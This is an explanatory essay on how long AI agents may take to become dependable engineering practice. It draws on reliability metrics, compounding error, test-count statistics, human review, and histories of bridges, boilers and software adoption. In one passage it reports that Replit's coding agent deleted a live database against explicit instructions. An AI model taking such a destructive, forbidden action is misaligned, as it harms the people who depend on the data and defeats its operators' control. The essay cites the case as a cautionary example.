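# How long agentic AI systems take to become reliable engineering practice

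## What it means for agents to be reliable engineering practice

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's database. Most agents today are built around a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Ordinary software around the model, called the scaffold, gives it tools and a memory and keeps calling it for the next step until the job ends. Companies already use agents to write code, handle customer requests and move records between systems. People disagree about how soon companies will be able to run agents as dependably as bridges, aircraft or banking software are expected to work.

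Some forecasters, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, expect agents to take a decade or more to become reliable engineering practice, citing how long earlier technologies took to get from a working demonstration to a dependable product. Others expect it to take a few years because agents are improving quickly. Their main evidence is the growth in time horizon, which is the length of task that the best models can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

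Some of the disagreement is over what "agent" means. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports no standard definition and compares two companies' versions. OpenAI's covers "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's is stricter, requiring the language model to direct its own process and tool use. A forecaster who counts a chatbot that looks up orders will find dependable agents already in use, but one who means a system that closes a company's books unattended will have to wait much longer.

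### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do in a fair share of attempts. Testers usually report it as average success: they run the agent on a few hundred tasks and count the ones it completes. Reliability is a different property, and Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, split it into four parts that they took from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. A reliable agent gives the same result when someone runs it again. It copes with a reworded instruction or a tool that times out. Its stated confidence tracks whether it is actually right, and when it does fail, the damage stays within bounds. (Twelve separate metrics sit under these headings.)

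Average success rates hide most of this. Suppose two agents each score 90% on a hundred tasks. The first completes the same ninety every time and always fails the other ten, while the second has a 90% chance of completing each task. The first agent's owner can learn which ten tasks to keep away from it, but the second agent's owner has to allow for failure on any task. If each agent has to do every task five times, the first still gets ninety tasks right on all five attempts and the second gets about fifty-nine. The average also doesn't show how bad a failure was. Rabanser and colleagues cite the coding agent of the software company Replit, which deleted a live database against explicit instructions. On a typical scorecard, that failure loses one point, the same as a date in the wrong format.

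In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) ran 19 models five times each on 467 tasks that involve calling business software over a network. (They work at Postman, which sells tools for that kind of work.) The models scored between 85% and 92% when one success in five attempts was enough, but between 42% and 86% when all five attempts had to succeed. The second measure is the one that matters to a business whose agent issues refunds, because a wrong refund goes out before anyone can try again.

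Engineers measure reliability in nines. A 90% success rate is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three, so each additional nine means a tenfold cut in failures. An agent that processes a thousand invoices a day makes a hundred mistakes a day at one nine and one a day at three. For comparison, Rabanser and colleagues report that the US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, or nine nines per flight hour.

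### Three clocks

A forecast that "agents will work" by some year could refer to any of three milestones. The first is capability, when a system can do a task at all. The second is dependability, when it succeeds often enough, and its failures are mild enough, for people to rely on it in live use. The third is routine use, when most organisations do the task that way by default.

Agents can come into routine use before or after they become dependable. AI coding assistants were widely adopted despite imperfect reliability, Rabanser and colleagues note, because a programmer reviews the output before it takes effect. A method can also work well for years before most practitioners learn it. So someone who cites a model's latest feat and someone who cites the scarcity of unattended agents in ordinary firms may both have their facts right but be referring to different milestones. Much of the disagreement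 over timetables would go away if each forecast named the milestone it predicts.

### Shaw's four characteristics of engineering

Mary Shaw, a software researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a workable definition of "engineering practice" in *Progress toward an Engineering Discipline of Software*. She lists four characteristics. Engineers make trade-offs because their time, knowledge and resources are limited. Codified knowledge, preferably science, shapes their designs; knowledge is codified when it is written down in theories, tables, handbooks or standards. Reference materials make that knowledge available. Engineers also analyze a design to predict the properties of the finished product. According to Shaw, ordinary people can then do "things that formerly required virtuosos".

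People who build agents face trade-offs. On the longest tasks in the Postman test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 3.6 points higher than an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek but cost about 22 times as much, and the margins of error overlapped. Codified knowledge exists but is very new. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the known ways of controlling an agent's errors and what each one assumes, but much of the work it cites on undoing an agent's mistakes is preprints from 2026. Reference materials are newer still. Lassiter and Bent built a public catalogue of methods for evaluating the traits that make a system an agent because they could find no standard one.

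Shaw doubts that software in general has met the standard of engineering, which on this view requires a level of assurance that protects public health and safety. Shaw's lecture cites a series of software failures, including a faulty update that destroyed a Japanese X-ray satellite. Agents are software, so they share its shortcomings. They are weakest on predictability, because small chances of error at each step compound over a long task.

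### The arithmetic of long tasks

If an agent must get all N steps of a task right, and it gets each step right with probability p regardless of how the other steps went, its chance of finishing without an error is p^N.

| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to about half |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

An agent with a 99% chance of completing each step correctly fails most hundred-step tasks. To complete 99.9% of those tasks, it needs a 99.999% chance of success on each step.

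This table supports optimistic and pessimistic conclusions equally well. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) rearranges the formula to find how many steps a task can have before its success rate drops to a chosen level s, which is ln s / ln p, where p is the success rate per step. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% appears as a gain of less than one point on a benchmark, but it makes the feasible task about ten times longer.

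Both readings assume that steps fail independently. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats this assumption as a useful null model, not a confirmed law. Wan and colleagues tested it by chaining up to twenty dependent subtasks. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the subtasks when they were run singly, so the formula predicts a pass rate of about 35% for a chain of twenty. The actual rate was 72.7%. Part of the difference is an artefact, because the grader mainly checks the last subtask and misses some earlier errors. The rest is probably real, because a model that handles the early part of an environment tends to handle the later part too, which concentrates failures in a few hard places instead of spreading them evenly across steps.

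Dependence between steps can also make a run less reliable. Wang and colleagues describe experiments from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* in which a model's later steps became less accurate after experimenters planted wrong answers in the record of its earlier work. Later steps build on the early mistake. *The Horizon Gap* therefore expects runs to split into two groups, those that go fine and those that derail badly, with no dependable way yet to tell in advance which group a run will fall into.

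The formula leaves out recovery. Wang and colleagues show why recovery matters with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or lost for good. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of being lost. If the agent never repairs errors, about one run in ten survives a hundred steps. If it has a 25% chance per step of noticing and fixing the error, about six in ten survive, even though it makes errors at the same rate. The numbers are invented, but it seems right that reliability depends heavily on an agent's ability to repair its errors.

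Actual agents look poor at this. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and found that in 68 of them, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68, the evidence was in an agent's input, but no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs, and no human checked its consistency.

With the right structure, error correction can let a system complete very long tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits its task into the smallest possible pieces and uses error checks and voting on each one. Without correction, a system would need to make fewer than one error per 1.4 million steps to have even a 50% chance of completing a million steps without a mistake. However, voting helps only where a step has a definite right answer on which separate attempts can agree, and much office work can't be divided into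 such steps.

The formula's estimates are therefore sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and nobody can yet work out by how much from an agent's design. Agent engineering thus lacks Shaw's fourth characteristic, so engineers have to measure reliability by running the agent many times and counting how often it succeeds.

### How many clean trials show a nine

Showing that an agent rarely fails takes many trials, and statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how many. If n independent trials produce no failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. An agent that fails on a fraction f of cases gets through n of them without failure with probability (1 − f)^n. Setting this probability to 5%, the accepted chance of being misled, gives f close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative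 Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, trace the rule to papers from 1981 and 1983 and call it very accurate when n is large.

Showing 99% reliability thus takes about 300 trials without a failure, 99.9% takes about 3,000, and 99.99% takes about 30,000. A single failure raises the requirement for 99.9% to about 4,700 trials. Common benchmarks are far too small for this. GAIA, one of the two that Rabanser and colleagues used, supplied 165 tasks, so even a perfect score would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.8%. Repeating the same tasks does not help much, since five runs of one task are not five independent samples of the work an agent will do.

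The trials must also resemble live use, someone has to determine whether each one succeeded, and the system has to stay the same throughout. The last condition is hard to meet because suppliers replace their models every few months, and a new model is strictly a new system, so the count starts again. A busy help desk might gather 3,000 cases in a week, but a firm that wants an agent to prepare its annual accounts never will, so the time needed to show that an agent is dependable can differ greatly between tasks of similar difficulty.

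Testing becomes impractical at very high levels of reliability. By the rule of three, demonstrating aviation's target of one catastrophe per billion flight hours would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, or 10,000 aircraft flying day and night for 34 years. Showing that a system is this reliable requires analysis that predicts how it will behave.

### What human review adds

Most organisations need the agent to reach the target together with its reviewers, not on its own. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives their combined success rate as R = c·a + (1 − c)·h, where c is the share of cases that go through without review, a is the success rate among those cases, and h is the success rate among the cases that go to a person.

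Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time, and a reviewer takes the 20% of cases in which it reports the least confidence and gets 95% of them right. If the agent's confidence predicts its accuracy well enough that 97.5% of the unreviewed cases are correct, the combined system is right 97% of the time. If its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, only 90% of the unreviewed cases are correct, and the combined system is right 91% of the time for the same amount of human labour. Chatrath and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI found this effect in an audit of patient records. Two agents scored 72.8% and 72.5% on their own. To reach 76%, which is still below 90%, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the second 29.6%.

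Those percentages depend on h, which the study assumed instead of measuring, and a later experiment is not needed to see that this gives reason to be wary. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes delivered plausible code with a hidden defect. The defective code passed the visible checks, but the instructions had warned participants that those checks covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

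To raise an agent's reliability from 90% to 99%, a reviewer must catch nine in ten of its errors. At the catch rate in this experiment, review would cut a 10% error rate to about 6%. The seven advanced programmers did better, fixing 57% of the defects, but that is still well short of 90%. Careful review also takes up time that the agent was supposed to save. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

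## How bridges and steam boilers became reliable

Bridges and steam boilers killed people for decades before they became dependable, and forecasts of slow progress for agents rely on histories like theirs. Some failures happened because engineers lacked the science to predict them, and others because no rule or inspector made anyone use what was already known. For agents, faster research and testing can shorten the wait for science but do little to speed up the arrival of rules and inspectors.

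### From craft to engineering

Shaw's lecture, the source of the four characteristics of engineering, also describes how a field acquires them. The field starts as a craft, in which talented builders work by intuition and learn from failures. Demand turns the craft into a commercial trade, which develops production methods and ways of managing projects. Scientists then study the problems that arise in the trade. Once they codify the answers, ordinary practitioners can use them, and the field becomes engineering. Builders can achieve a lot before that point. For example, McConnell (2001), summarising Shaw, places Reims Cathedral in the commercial stage.

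Shaw uses bridges as the model case and dates the steps like this:

| Date | State of knowledge about bridges |
|---|---|
| 1st century | Roman builders progress through failure and repair, without using mathematics to set size or shape |
| 15th to 17th centuries | Rules of thumb about proportions; early explanations of arches (Brunelleschi) and beams (Galileo) |
| 1700 | Good theories of statics and strength of materials |
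| 1750 | Reference tables showing how building materials behave |
| 1850 | Engineers can analyse a bridge formally |
| 1900 | Methods for analysing structures in place |
| 1950 | Theory organised into a system |
| 2000 | Automated design |

The last entry refers to simple bridges. Pennsylvania's transport department requires engineers to use its software for these, which takes a bridge with a span of 18 to 200 feet from problem definition to finished drawings.

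The date of 1700 looks too early for strength of materials, which Shaw credits to Coulomb and Navier. Coulomb was born in 1736, and Navier published his main work on the subject in 1826. The year 1700 fits statics, the study of forces in balance, which Shaw credits to Varignon and Newton. Correcting the date shortens the gap between a usable theory of bending and the formal analysis of a bridge from 150 years to about 25. Most of the delay went into finding the theory, which needed a clear concept of force and then calculus.

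The table also shows when people codified their knowledge, which is different from when bridges became safe to use. Roman construction methods lasted until the nineteenth century. Agents could likewise be dependable in some uses long before anyone has a theory of them, so the table's two thousand years are a poor guide to how long agents will take to become dependable.

### Four bridge failures

In the 1840s, British railway companies built faster than engineering theory advanced. According to *Design Complacency* (Velez, 2013), engineers often learned how a new bridge would perform only after building it, and they copied the ones that did well. Robert Stephenson's bridge over the River Dee at Chester had 98-foot spans, nearly 10 feet longer than any earlier bridge of its type. Each girder consisted of three cast-iron pieces bolted end to end, with wrought-iron ties to take the tension that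 cast iron resists poorly. The cast iron alone had a safety factor of about 1.5, meaning it could bear one and a half times the expected load. Stephenson relied on the ties to raise that figure but could not calculate by how much, and the ties worked loose as the girders sagged.

The bridge passed its trial in 1846, when three linked trains weighing about 90 tons crossed it. Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian at Duke University, recounts in American Scientist (2004) that the government inspector disliked this type of girder but approved it because so many seemed to be working. In May 1847, hours after workers added 18 tons of stone ballast, a span collapsed under a passenger train, killing five people.

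A Royal Commission reported two years later that cast iron was strong under a steady load but tended to fail after fewer than 900 cycles of a moving one. Stephenson switched to wrought-iron tubes. His fellow engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel agreed that cast-iron bridges were faulty, but complained that the commission's new regulations were holding the industry back. Engineers had lacked this knowledge before the collapse, but railways kept old cast-iron bridges in service even after the report. One broke under a goods train in Derbyshire in 1860, and another under an express in south London in 1891.

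The Tay Bridge in Scotland, the longest in the world when it opened in 1878, fell in a gale the next year with 75 passengers on it. Its designer, Thomas Bouch, had allowed for a wind pressure of 10 pounds per square foot, while French and American engineers were using 40 to 50, according to Tay Bridge Disaster's *Wind Theory*. Bouch took the figure from advice about a different bridge, with a span so long that local gusts would average out. The Open University's *Conclusion of the BoT enquiry* records that two members of the official inquiry found no wind pressure requirement from the Board of Trade, which oversaw railway safety, and no understood rule within the profession. Better figures were already in use abroad, but Britain had no institution to make engineers use them.

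The government acted quickly after the Tay Bridge collapsed, appointing a committee on wind-pressure rules by July 1880, according to Hansard. Parliament ordered officials to inspect the replacement for Bouch's planned Forth Bridge at every stage, according to The Open University. A wind rule alone might not have saved the Tay Bridge. The inquiry heard of badly cast columns, and the man Bouch had appointed to inspect the bridge was a bricklayer. Petroski describes a later study of photographs of the wreckage that points to metal fatigue in the fastenings.

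The Quebec Bridge, which was to have the world's longest cantilever span at 1,800 feet, collapsed during construction in 1907. Only 11 of the 86 workers on it survived. The designers had underestimated the bridge's own weight and never corrected the figure. Structure magazine's *Quebec Bridge Part 2* reports that, according to the Royal Commission, engineers also did not know enough about steel columns under load to design such a bridge economically. The commission's report, published by the Government of Canada, states that there was "no established system of design for large compression members", so the design depended on one engineer's judgement.

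Engineers lacked the science to predict that the Quebec Bridge's columns would fail, though a test could have shown it. Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge collapse* reports that after the collapse, investigators loaded one-third-scale copies of the columns, which "failed explosively". Designers went back to suspension bridges for the longest spans.

Suspension bridges grew lighter and narrower until 1940, when a 42-mile-an-hour wind destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, designed by Leon Moisseiff. Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle* reports that its deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for New York's George Washington Bridge, and that its length was 72 times its width, more than double the George Washington's ratio. Investigators nevertheless concluded that the design followed accepted practice. Nobody had a full theory of how wind sets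 a slender deck moving, but engineers in the 1850s knew from earlier collapses that it did, and they added stiffening trusses and stays. These worked so well that later designers forgot the danger and left them out. The collapse prompted research into wind dynamics, and the replacement bridge had stiffening trusses.

### The thirty-year pattern

In 1977 the engineers Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents. They noticed that the Dee, Tay, Quebec and Tacoma collapses, along with those of two steel box-girder bridges in 1970, came about thirty years apart (32, 28, 33 and 30 years). They argued that in each case the designers had provided the strength the accepted method required but had unknowingly introduced "a new type of behaviour". An effect that hardly mattered in small bridges, such as wind on the deck, became decisive in large ones. By then the designers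 had forgotten the method's assumptions and limits. *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012) lists the changes Sibly found in the years before such collapses, usually in combination: longer spans, more slender structures, more confidence in analysis and smaller safety factors.

Petroski used the idea to predict that a major bridge would fail around 2000. The most likely candidate was the cable-stayed bridge, whose spans were growing quickly and whose cables had begun to shake. No cable-stayed bridge collapsed, but Petroski counted two footbridges as failures instead. The Passerelle Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London swayed so much when they opened in 1999 and 2000 that the authorities closed them. When a road bridge in Minneapolis fell in 2007, Petroski told Discover that the date "might still be in the range", but later excluded it because undersized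 plates, rather than a new type of behaviour, had caused the collapse.

A pattern is hard to refute if it can include a swaying footbridge but leave out a fatal collapse. Five episodes picked from 143 accidents are also weak evidence for a cycle, and Sibly and Walker themselves offered the interval as a point for discussion. *Engineering Dreams Into Disaster* (2026) reports that Robert Scanlan of Johns Hopkins University dismissed the idea, arguing that engineers avoid catastrophes by repeatedly checking their work.

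The explanation for the failures is much better supported than the interval, because it rests on what investigators found in each case. It also suggests that a good record can make the next failure more likely if people treat that record as permission to go further. In *Case Histories and the Study of Structural Failures*, Petroski (1995) writes that engineers seem to have paid the least attention to past failures when technology was changing fastest.

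### Exploding boilers

Boilers exploded often enough for people to measure the effect of each remedy. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who studies accidents, tells their history in "High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software" (reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021). James Watt built low-pressure engines and opposed higher pressures because of the danger of explosion. High-pressure engines appeared soon after his patent expired in 1800, and they first came into wide use on steamboats. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848.

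Engineers understood the steam engine far better than its boiler. They added safety valves, and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if the boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing because nobody yet knew what caused them. Designers had also assumed that operators would be careful, but many had little training and could get more work done by overriding the safety devices.

Governments were slow to regulate steam boilers. A British parliamentary committee recommended frequent inspections in 1817, but nothing came of it. At about the same time, Philadelphia's city council investigated the accidents and sent a report to the state legislature, which did not act on it. US Senator Thomas Hart Benton helped defeat a bill on boiler explosions, saying that steamboat owners were mostly men of the highest integrity and that he always asked whether the machinery was in good order before boarding.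 Early laws compensated the families of the dead but set no inspection criteria, and they did not reduce the explosions.

The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used the federal government's first grant for technological research to run six years of experiments. Its reports disproved popular theories about boiler explosions and gave guidelines for building boilers. In 1852, after hundreds more deaths, Congress passed a law that created the first federal agency to regulate private business. The law reduced steamboat accidents even though, according to Leveson, scientists did not understand how boilers generate steam until well after the middle of the century.

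It covered only steamboats, and boilers in American factories and locomotives kept exploding. Britain enforced strict standards in the later nineteenth century. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States, which had about twice the population. Engineers in both countries could read the same science, so most of that difference was probably due to enforcement.

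Insurers helped make boilers more reliable. Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured, which gave owners a financial reason to maintain them. Massachusetts wrote boiler rules in 1907, two years after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued a national code in 1914–15. The national code came about a century after Philadelphia's inquiry, and for at least the second half of that time the main obstacle was institutional.

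Rules also had drawbacks. Leveson notes that people blamed Britain's strict regulation of high-voltage electricity for its slow adoption there. British engineers replied that the Americans had adopted it faster but had more accidents as a result.

### Licensing engineers

Explosions were largely what led to the 1852 law requiring the people who ran steamboat boilers to hold licences. The first American law to license the engineers who design things did not follow a disaster. Wyoming passed it in 1907, months before the Quebec Bridge fell, because the state engineer, Clarence Johnston, kept receiving maps for water-rights applications from unqualified people who had signed themselves as engineers. Disaster played a part in later licensing, as when Texas passed its law in 1937 after a gas explosion killed about 300 people at a school.

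A state could have examined engineers on statics decades earlier, since this required no new scientific discovery, but states were slow to decide to do it. When Leveson wrote in the early 1990s, many US government standards required a licensed engineer on critical projects but had no similar requirement for the people writing the software.

### How well the comparison fits agents

Bridge builders had the advantage of stable materials. A table of iron's strength from 1750 is still right for the same iron, so later engineers could use what was learned from each failure. Agents depend on models that suppliers replace every few months, and what a team learns about one model's mistakes may not hold for the next. MediaPost's *Is 'Obsolescence Before Maturity' AI's Fate?* reports a remark from an event held by the research firm Gartner that most agent projects will probably be obsolete before they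 can mature. This is second-hand opinion with no measurements behind it. Programmers had a similar worry in the 1990s, when ever cheaper and faster hardware was undermining their habits. In *Software Chronic Crisis* (1994), the computer scientist Cliff Jones says "we are standing on shifting sands".

Builders also changed materials, from cast iron to wrought iron, steel and reinforced concrete, but the laws of mechanics carried over. For agents, practices that do not depend on the model should carry over too, such as limiting what an agent can delete, keeping a way to undo its actions and recording what it did. A list of the tasks that one model gets wrong will probably be out of date once that model is replaced. Iron never improved by itself, but a better model can remove whole classes of error without anyone having understood them. Rapid replacement therefore makes agents harder to predict,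 but not necessarily less dependable.

Agents are much easier to test than bridges. A bridge builder gets one full-size trial, while a team can run an agent thousands of times in a simulated workplace and try each new model on every case the old one failed. Showing 99.9% reliability takes 3,000 runs without a failure, which would be impractical for a bridge but is feasible for many office tasks. Repeated testing should therefore eliminate common, recognisable errors much faster than bridge builders could.

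Testing will do less for errors that nobody thinks to test for. The foundry tested the Dee bridge's girders with even loads, although the track would rest on one side of them. Before the Passerelle Solferino opened, 150 people danced on it to a beat meant to reveal vibration, but it still swayed on its first day because people walking pushed it sideways. In *Failed Bridges*, reviewed by The Happy Pontist (2010), Joachim Scheer found hardly any collapses that more detailed calculation would have prevented. Most resulted from possibilities that no one had considered, or from rashness. Sibly and Walker's explanation applies to agents without much change. A company whose agent has handled small refunds well for a year may let it handle large ones, or stop checking its work, and so move outside the conditions in which the agent performed well.

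More testing also can't create inspections or laws. Effective regulation of American steamboats took about 35 years, while the Tay Bridge disaster led to a committee within seven months, so these delays depend heavily on how visible the harm is. A train falling into a river leads to a public inquiry, but if an agent corrupts a company's records, the failure may never become public, and other companies then learn nothing from it.

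Many agents do not need to be as safe as a bridge. In a talk reported in InfoQ's *Software* (2015), Shaw said that the need for engineering depends on how serious a failure would be and whether people could step in before it did damage. The long delays with bridges and boilers are therefore most relevant to agents that run unattended where a mistake could be catastrophic, and much less relevant to an agent that drafts invoices for a clerk to check.

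## How long software methods took to spread

The best-known study of the question found that new software methods took an average of 17 years to go from an early idea to general use, even though such methods need no new physics and usually no legislation. This record is a better comparison for agents than the history of bridges, because agents are software built by software companies. Coding agents have spread much faster than anything in the study, but the practices that would make agents dependable may spread at closer to the old pace.

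### From the 1968 conference to a "chronic crisis"

In October 1968 the NATO Science Committee brought more than fifty people from eleven countries to Garmisch, in Germany, to discuss problems with software. Large projects ran late and missed their specifications, and society was coming to depend on systems that were not reliable enough. Naur and Randell (1969) write in the conference report, *Software Engineering*, that the organisers chose the phrase "software engineering" as a provocation. The phrase, which Shaw describes as "Aspiration, not description", implied that software makers needed the kind of theory and practical discipline that older branches of engineering already had.

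The conference did not change practice quickly. Haigh (2010) finds in *Crisis, What Crisis* that software engineering had little immediate effect on business computing in the 1970s. Many attendees at Garmisch had wanted to base programming on mathematics, but practitioners mostly adopted other approaches that suited them better.

Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, checked how far practitioners had absorbed what the field already knew. Boehm, who worked at the American contractor TRW, compared ten lessons about running software projects with 50 term papers in which students described recent projects around Los Angeles. People applied the lessons in roughly half the experiences and ignored them in the rest. One lesson was to write testable requirements, but a project in the sample asked for an "appropriate response" from its program and kept such phrases through weeks of design review.

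W. A. Hosier had published the lessons 18 years earlier, in a 1961 paper based on American air-defence and missile-warning systems. The figure of about half is rough, because it comes from one lecturer's reading of student papers, but it is still a poor result after that long.

Boehm offered six reasons for the delay:

- The field was growing so fast that techniques needed revising and newcomers had to relearn old lessons.
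- Universities did not teach the lessons. Of 20 issues that professors considered important, courses gave only two the attention they deserved.
- Companies rarely adopted an idea until someone had used it successfully on a similar job.
- Programmers resisted planning and preferred to start writing code.
- Managers rewarded the "indispensable" programmer who kept the whole design in his head and rescued the project in a crisis.
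- Many people thought software engineering meant programming alone, and neglected cost, planning and users.

People knew what to do but had too little reason to do it, as with boilers in the later nineteenth century. The list does not include a lack of technical knowledge.

Fifteen years after Boehm's paper, *Software's Chronic Crisis* (Gibbs, 1994) found the industry still in trouble. Errors in baggage-handling software had kept Denver's new airport empty for nine months, at a cost of $1.1 million a day. For every six large systems that went into operation, companies cancelled two others. The Software Engineering Institute, a think tank funded by the US military, had helped develop a five-level scale for how well an organisation controls its software work. About 75% of the 261 organisations rated were on the lowest level.

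Only two teams had reached the top level. One of them wrote the space shuttle's on-board software and could reliably predict how many bugs each new version would contain, the kind of prediction Shaw expects of engineers. Raytheon's equipment division climbed two levels within three years of failing an assessment, after it began spending $1 million a year on inspections, testing guidelines and training. A determined organisation could therefore improve in a few years, although most of the industry had not done so in 25 years. The first companies to run agents dependably may likewise be far ahead of the typical company.

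### Redwine and Riddle's study

In 1985 Samuel Redwine, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, and William Riddle, of the company Software Design and Analysis, published "Software Technology Maturation". The US Defense Department was worried that new methods were arriving too slowly for its growing software systems, and Redwine and Riddle wanted to know how long a new idea took to become common practice.

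They studied 17 technologies, most from the 1960s and 1970s. *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering* (Pfleeger, 1998) lists them, including the Unix operating system, structured programming (a disciplined way of organising code), methods for estimating costs, formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) and a US Air Force regulation on software.

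Redwine and Riddle divided each technology's history into six phases. Locklear (2019), in *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security*, describes the phases and the event that ends each one:

| Phase | What happens | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic research | Researchers investigate ideas and concepts | A key idea or a clear statement of the problem appears |
| 2. Concept formulation | Ideas circulate informally; people publish solutions to parts of the problem | A paper or demonstration presents a clear solution |
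| 3. Development and extension | People try the technology out and extend it towards a full solution | A usable version becomes available |
| 4. Internal enhancement and exploration | The developers apply it to real problems, stabilise it and write training materials | People outside the development group start using it |
| 5. External enhancement and exploration | A wider group does the same things | Substantial evidence of value and applicability exists |
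| 6. Popularization | Suppliers market production-quality versions and use spreads | No end point; the milestones are use by 40% and then 70% of the community |

The technologies took between 11 and 23 years to be ready for popularization, with an average of 17. Redwine and Riddle gave the typical time as 15 to 20 years, and Riddle had already given an estimate of "eighteen plus or minus three" in the title of a 1984 paper. Getting from a working technology to wide availability took 7.5 years on average, so more than half of the 17 years went into producing something that worked. The fourth phase alone always took at least three years.

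Estimates of how long a method took to spread depend on where the count starts and ends. Pfleeger counts from concept formulation, while Locklear counts from basic research, which comes earlier. Shaw dates the start of basic research on software architecture, the study of how large programs fit together, to 1985, concept formulation to 1992 and popularization to 2000. That makes 15 years by Locklear's count and eight by Pfleeger's, though the phases overlapped and internal exploration continued until 2003. Both counts end when popularization begins, so they leave out the further time before 40% or 70% of practitioners use the method.

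Other rules of thumb differ partly because they use different endpoints. USENIX's *Life Is Not a State-Machine*, the abstract of a 2007 talk, gives at least 10 to 15 years for a technology to mature enough for wide adoption. Mother Jones' *Here's Why It Takes So Long to Move From Concept to Commercial Success* (2013) reports that computing concepts take about 30 years to reach the mass market. Its examples include the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which began in 1969, about three decades before most American consumers were online.

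### What speeds adoption up or slows it down

Redwine and Riddle were mainly interested in how to shorten these times. They sorted the influences they found into three groups, which Locklear sets out in full:

| Effect on adoption | Factors |
|---|---|
| Necessary | A thoroughly developed idea; a clearly recognised need; the ability to adapt to different users' practices; reports of good experience elsewhere; committed management; training with plenty of examples |
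| Helpful | Earlier successes by the same creators; incentives, such as contracts that require the technology; managers who understand modern software; expert help close at hand; latent demand; simplicity; being a small extension of something already in use |
| Obstructive | The time it takes to spread a technology inside an organisation; high cost in money or learning time; purchasing and contracting rules; people who feel threatened by a change to work they do well; technology so easy to modify that users keep altering it |

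They thought that trying to spread a technology without the necessary factors was almost pointless. Obstructive factors delayed adoption but did not stop it. Latent demand had the strongest effect, because people who already recognised a crucial need adopted a solution almost at once.

Redwine and Riddle thought there was a limit to how much anyone could speed up the process, even with every advantage. They advised spreading a technology in small steps, trying it out and carefully collecting evidence of its value. But Pfleeger reports that many companies adopted the Software Engineering Institute's five-level model before anyone had begun to measure its benefits, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence insisted on formal methods for safety-critical software when there was little evidence of how much they helped.

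### Why the 17-year average is a weak guide

The study covered a small, hand-picked set of technologies that have little in common. An operating system is a product people can install, a regulation is an order, and "software engineering principles" is almost a whole field. Pfleeger criticises this loose definition of "technology", although the times were long for every type.

Locklear reproduces dates for 14 technologies, only six of which had reached popularization by 1985. If the 17-year average comes from those six, it leaves out slower technologies, such as formal verification, that had not yet reached that stage, and the true average would have been longer.

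Redwine and Riddle said they had too few cases to establish what was normal. They also thought it would be difficult, if not impossible, to predict one technology's timeline from those of others, which is what anyone who applies their average to agents is trying to do.

Their timelines also measure how far a technology has spread, which is a poor guide to how well it works. Zelkowitz, Wallace and Binkley, in *Impediments to Software Engineering Technology Transfer*, observe that software companies often adopt new technologies without convincing evidence and ignore others that published data support. Adoption can also be reversed. Pfleeger describes organisations that bought their programmers expensive tools for automating software design, which the suppliers then withdrew.

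The 70% milestone may be a better sign of dependability than the 40% one. Pfleeger cites the sociologist Everett Rogers, who grouped adopters of an innovation by how early they adopt it. The 40% mark falls among the "early majority", who will try something that others have shown to be effective, and the 70% mark falls among the "late majority", who want most of the uncertainty settled first. But the late majority may also adopt because of pressure from competitors or colleagues, so even 70% adoption doesn't prove that a technology works reliably.

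### Agents on the same scale

Language-model agents took shape in about 2022. In October of that year, researchers at Princeton and Google published ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning in writing and taking an action such as a search. If agents take as long from 2022 as the fastest case in the study, they will be ready for general use in 2033. They would be ready in 2039 if they take the average time, and in 2045 if they take as long as the slowest case.

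Choosing 2022 as the starting date treats language-model agents as a new technology. That seems reasonable, but it leaves out older research and so favors the argument that agents have progressed quickly. Researchers were building other kinds of software agent in the 1990s, and counting the 17-year average from 1995 gives 2012, well before language models made agents useful.

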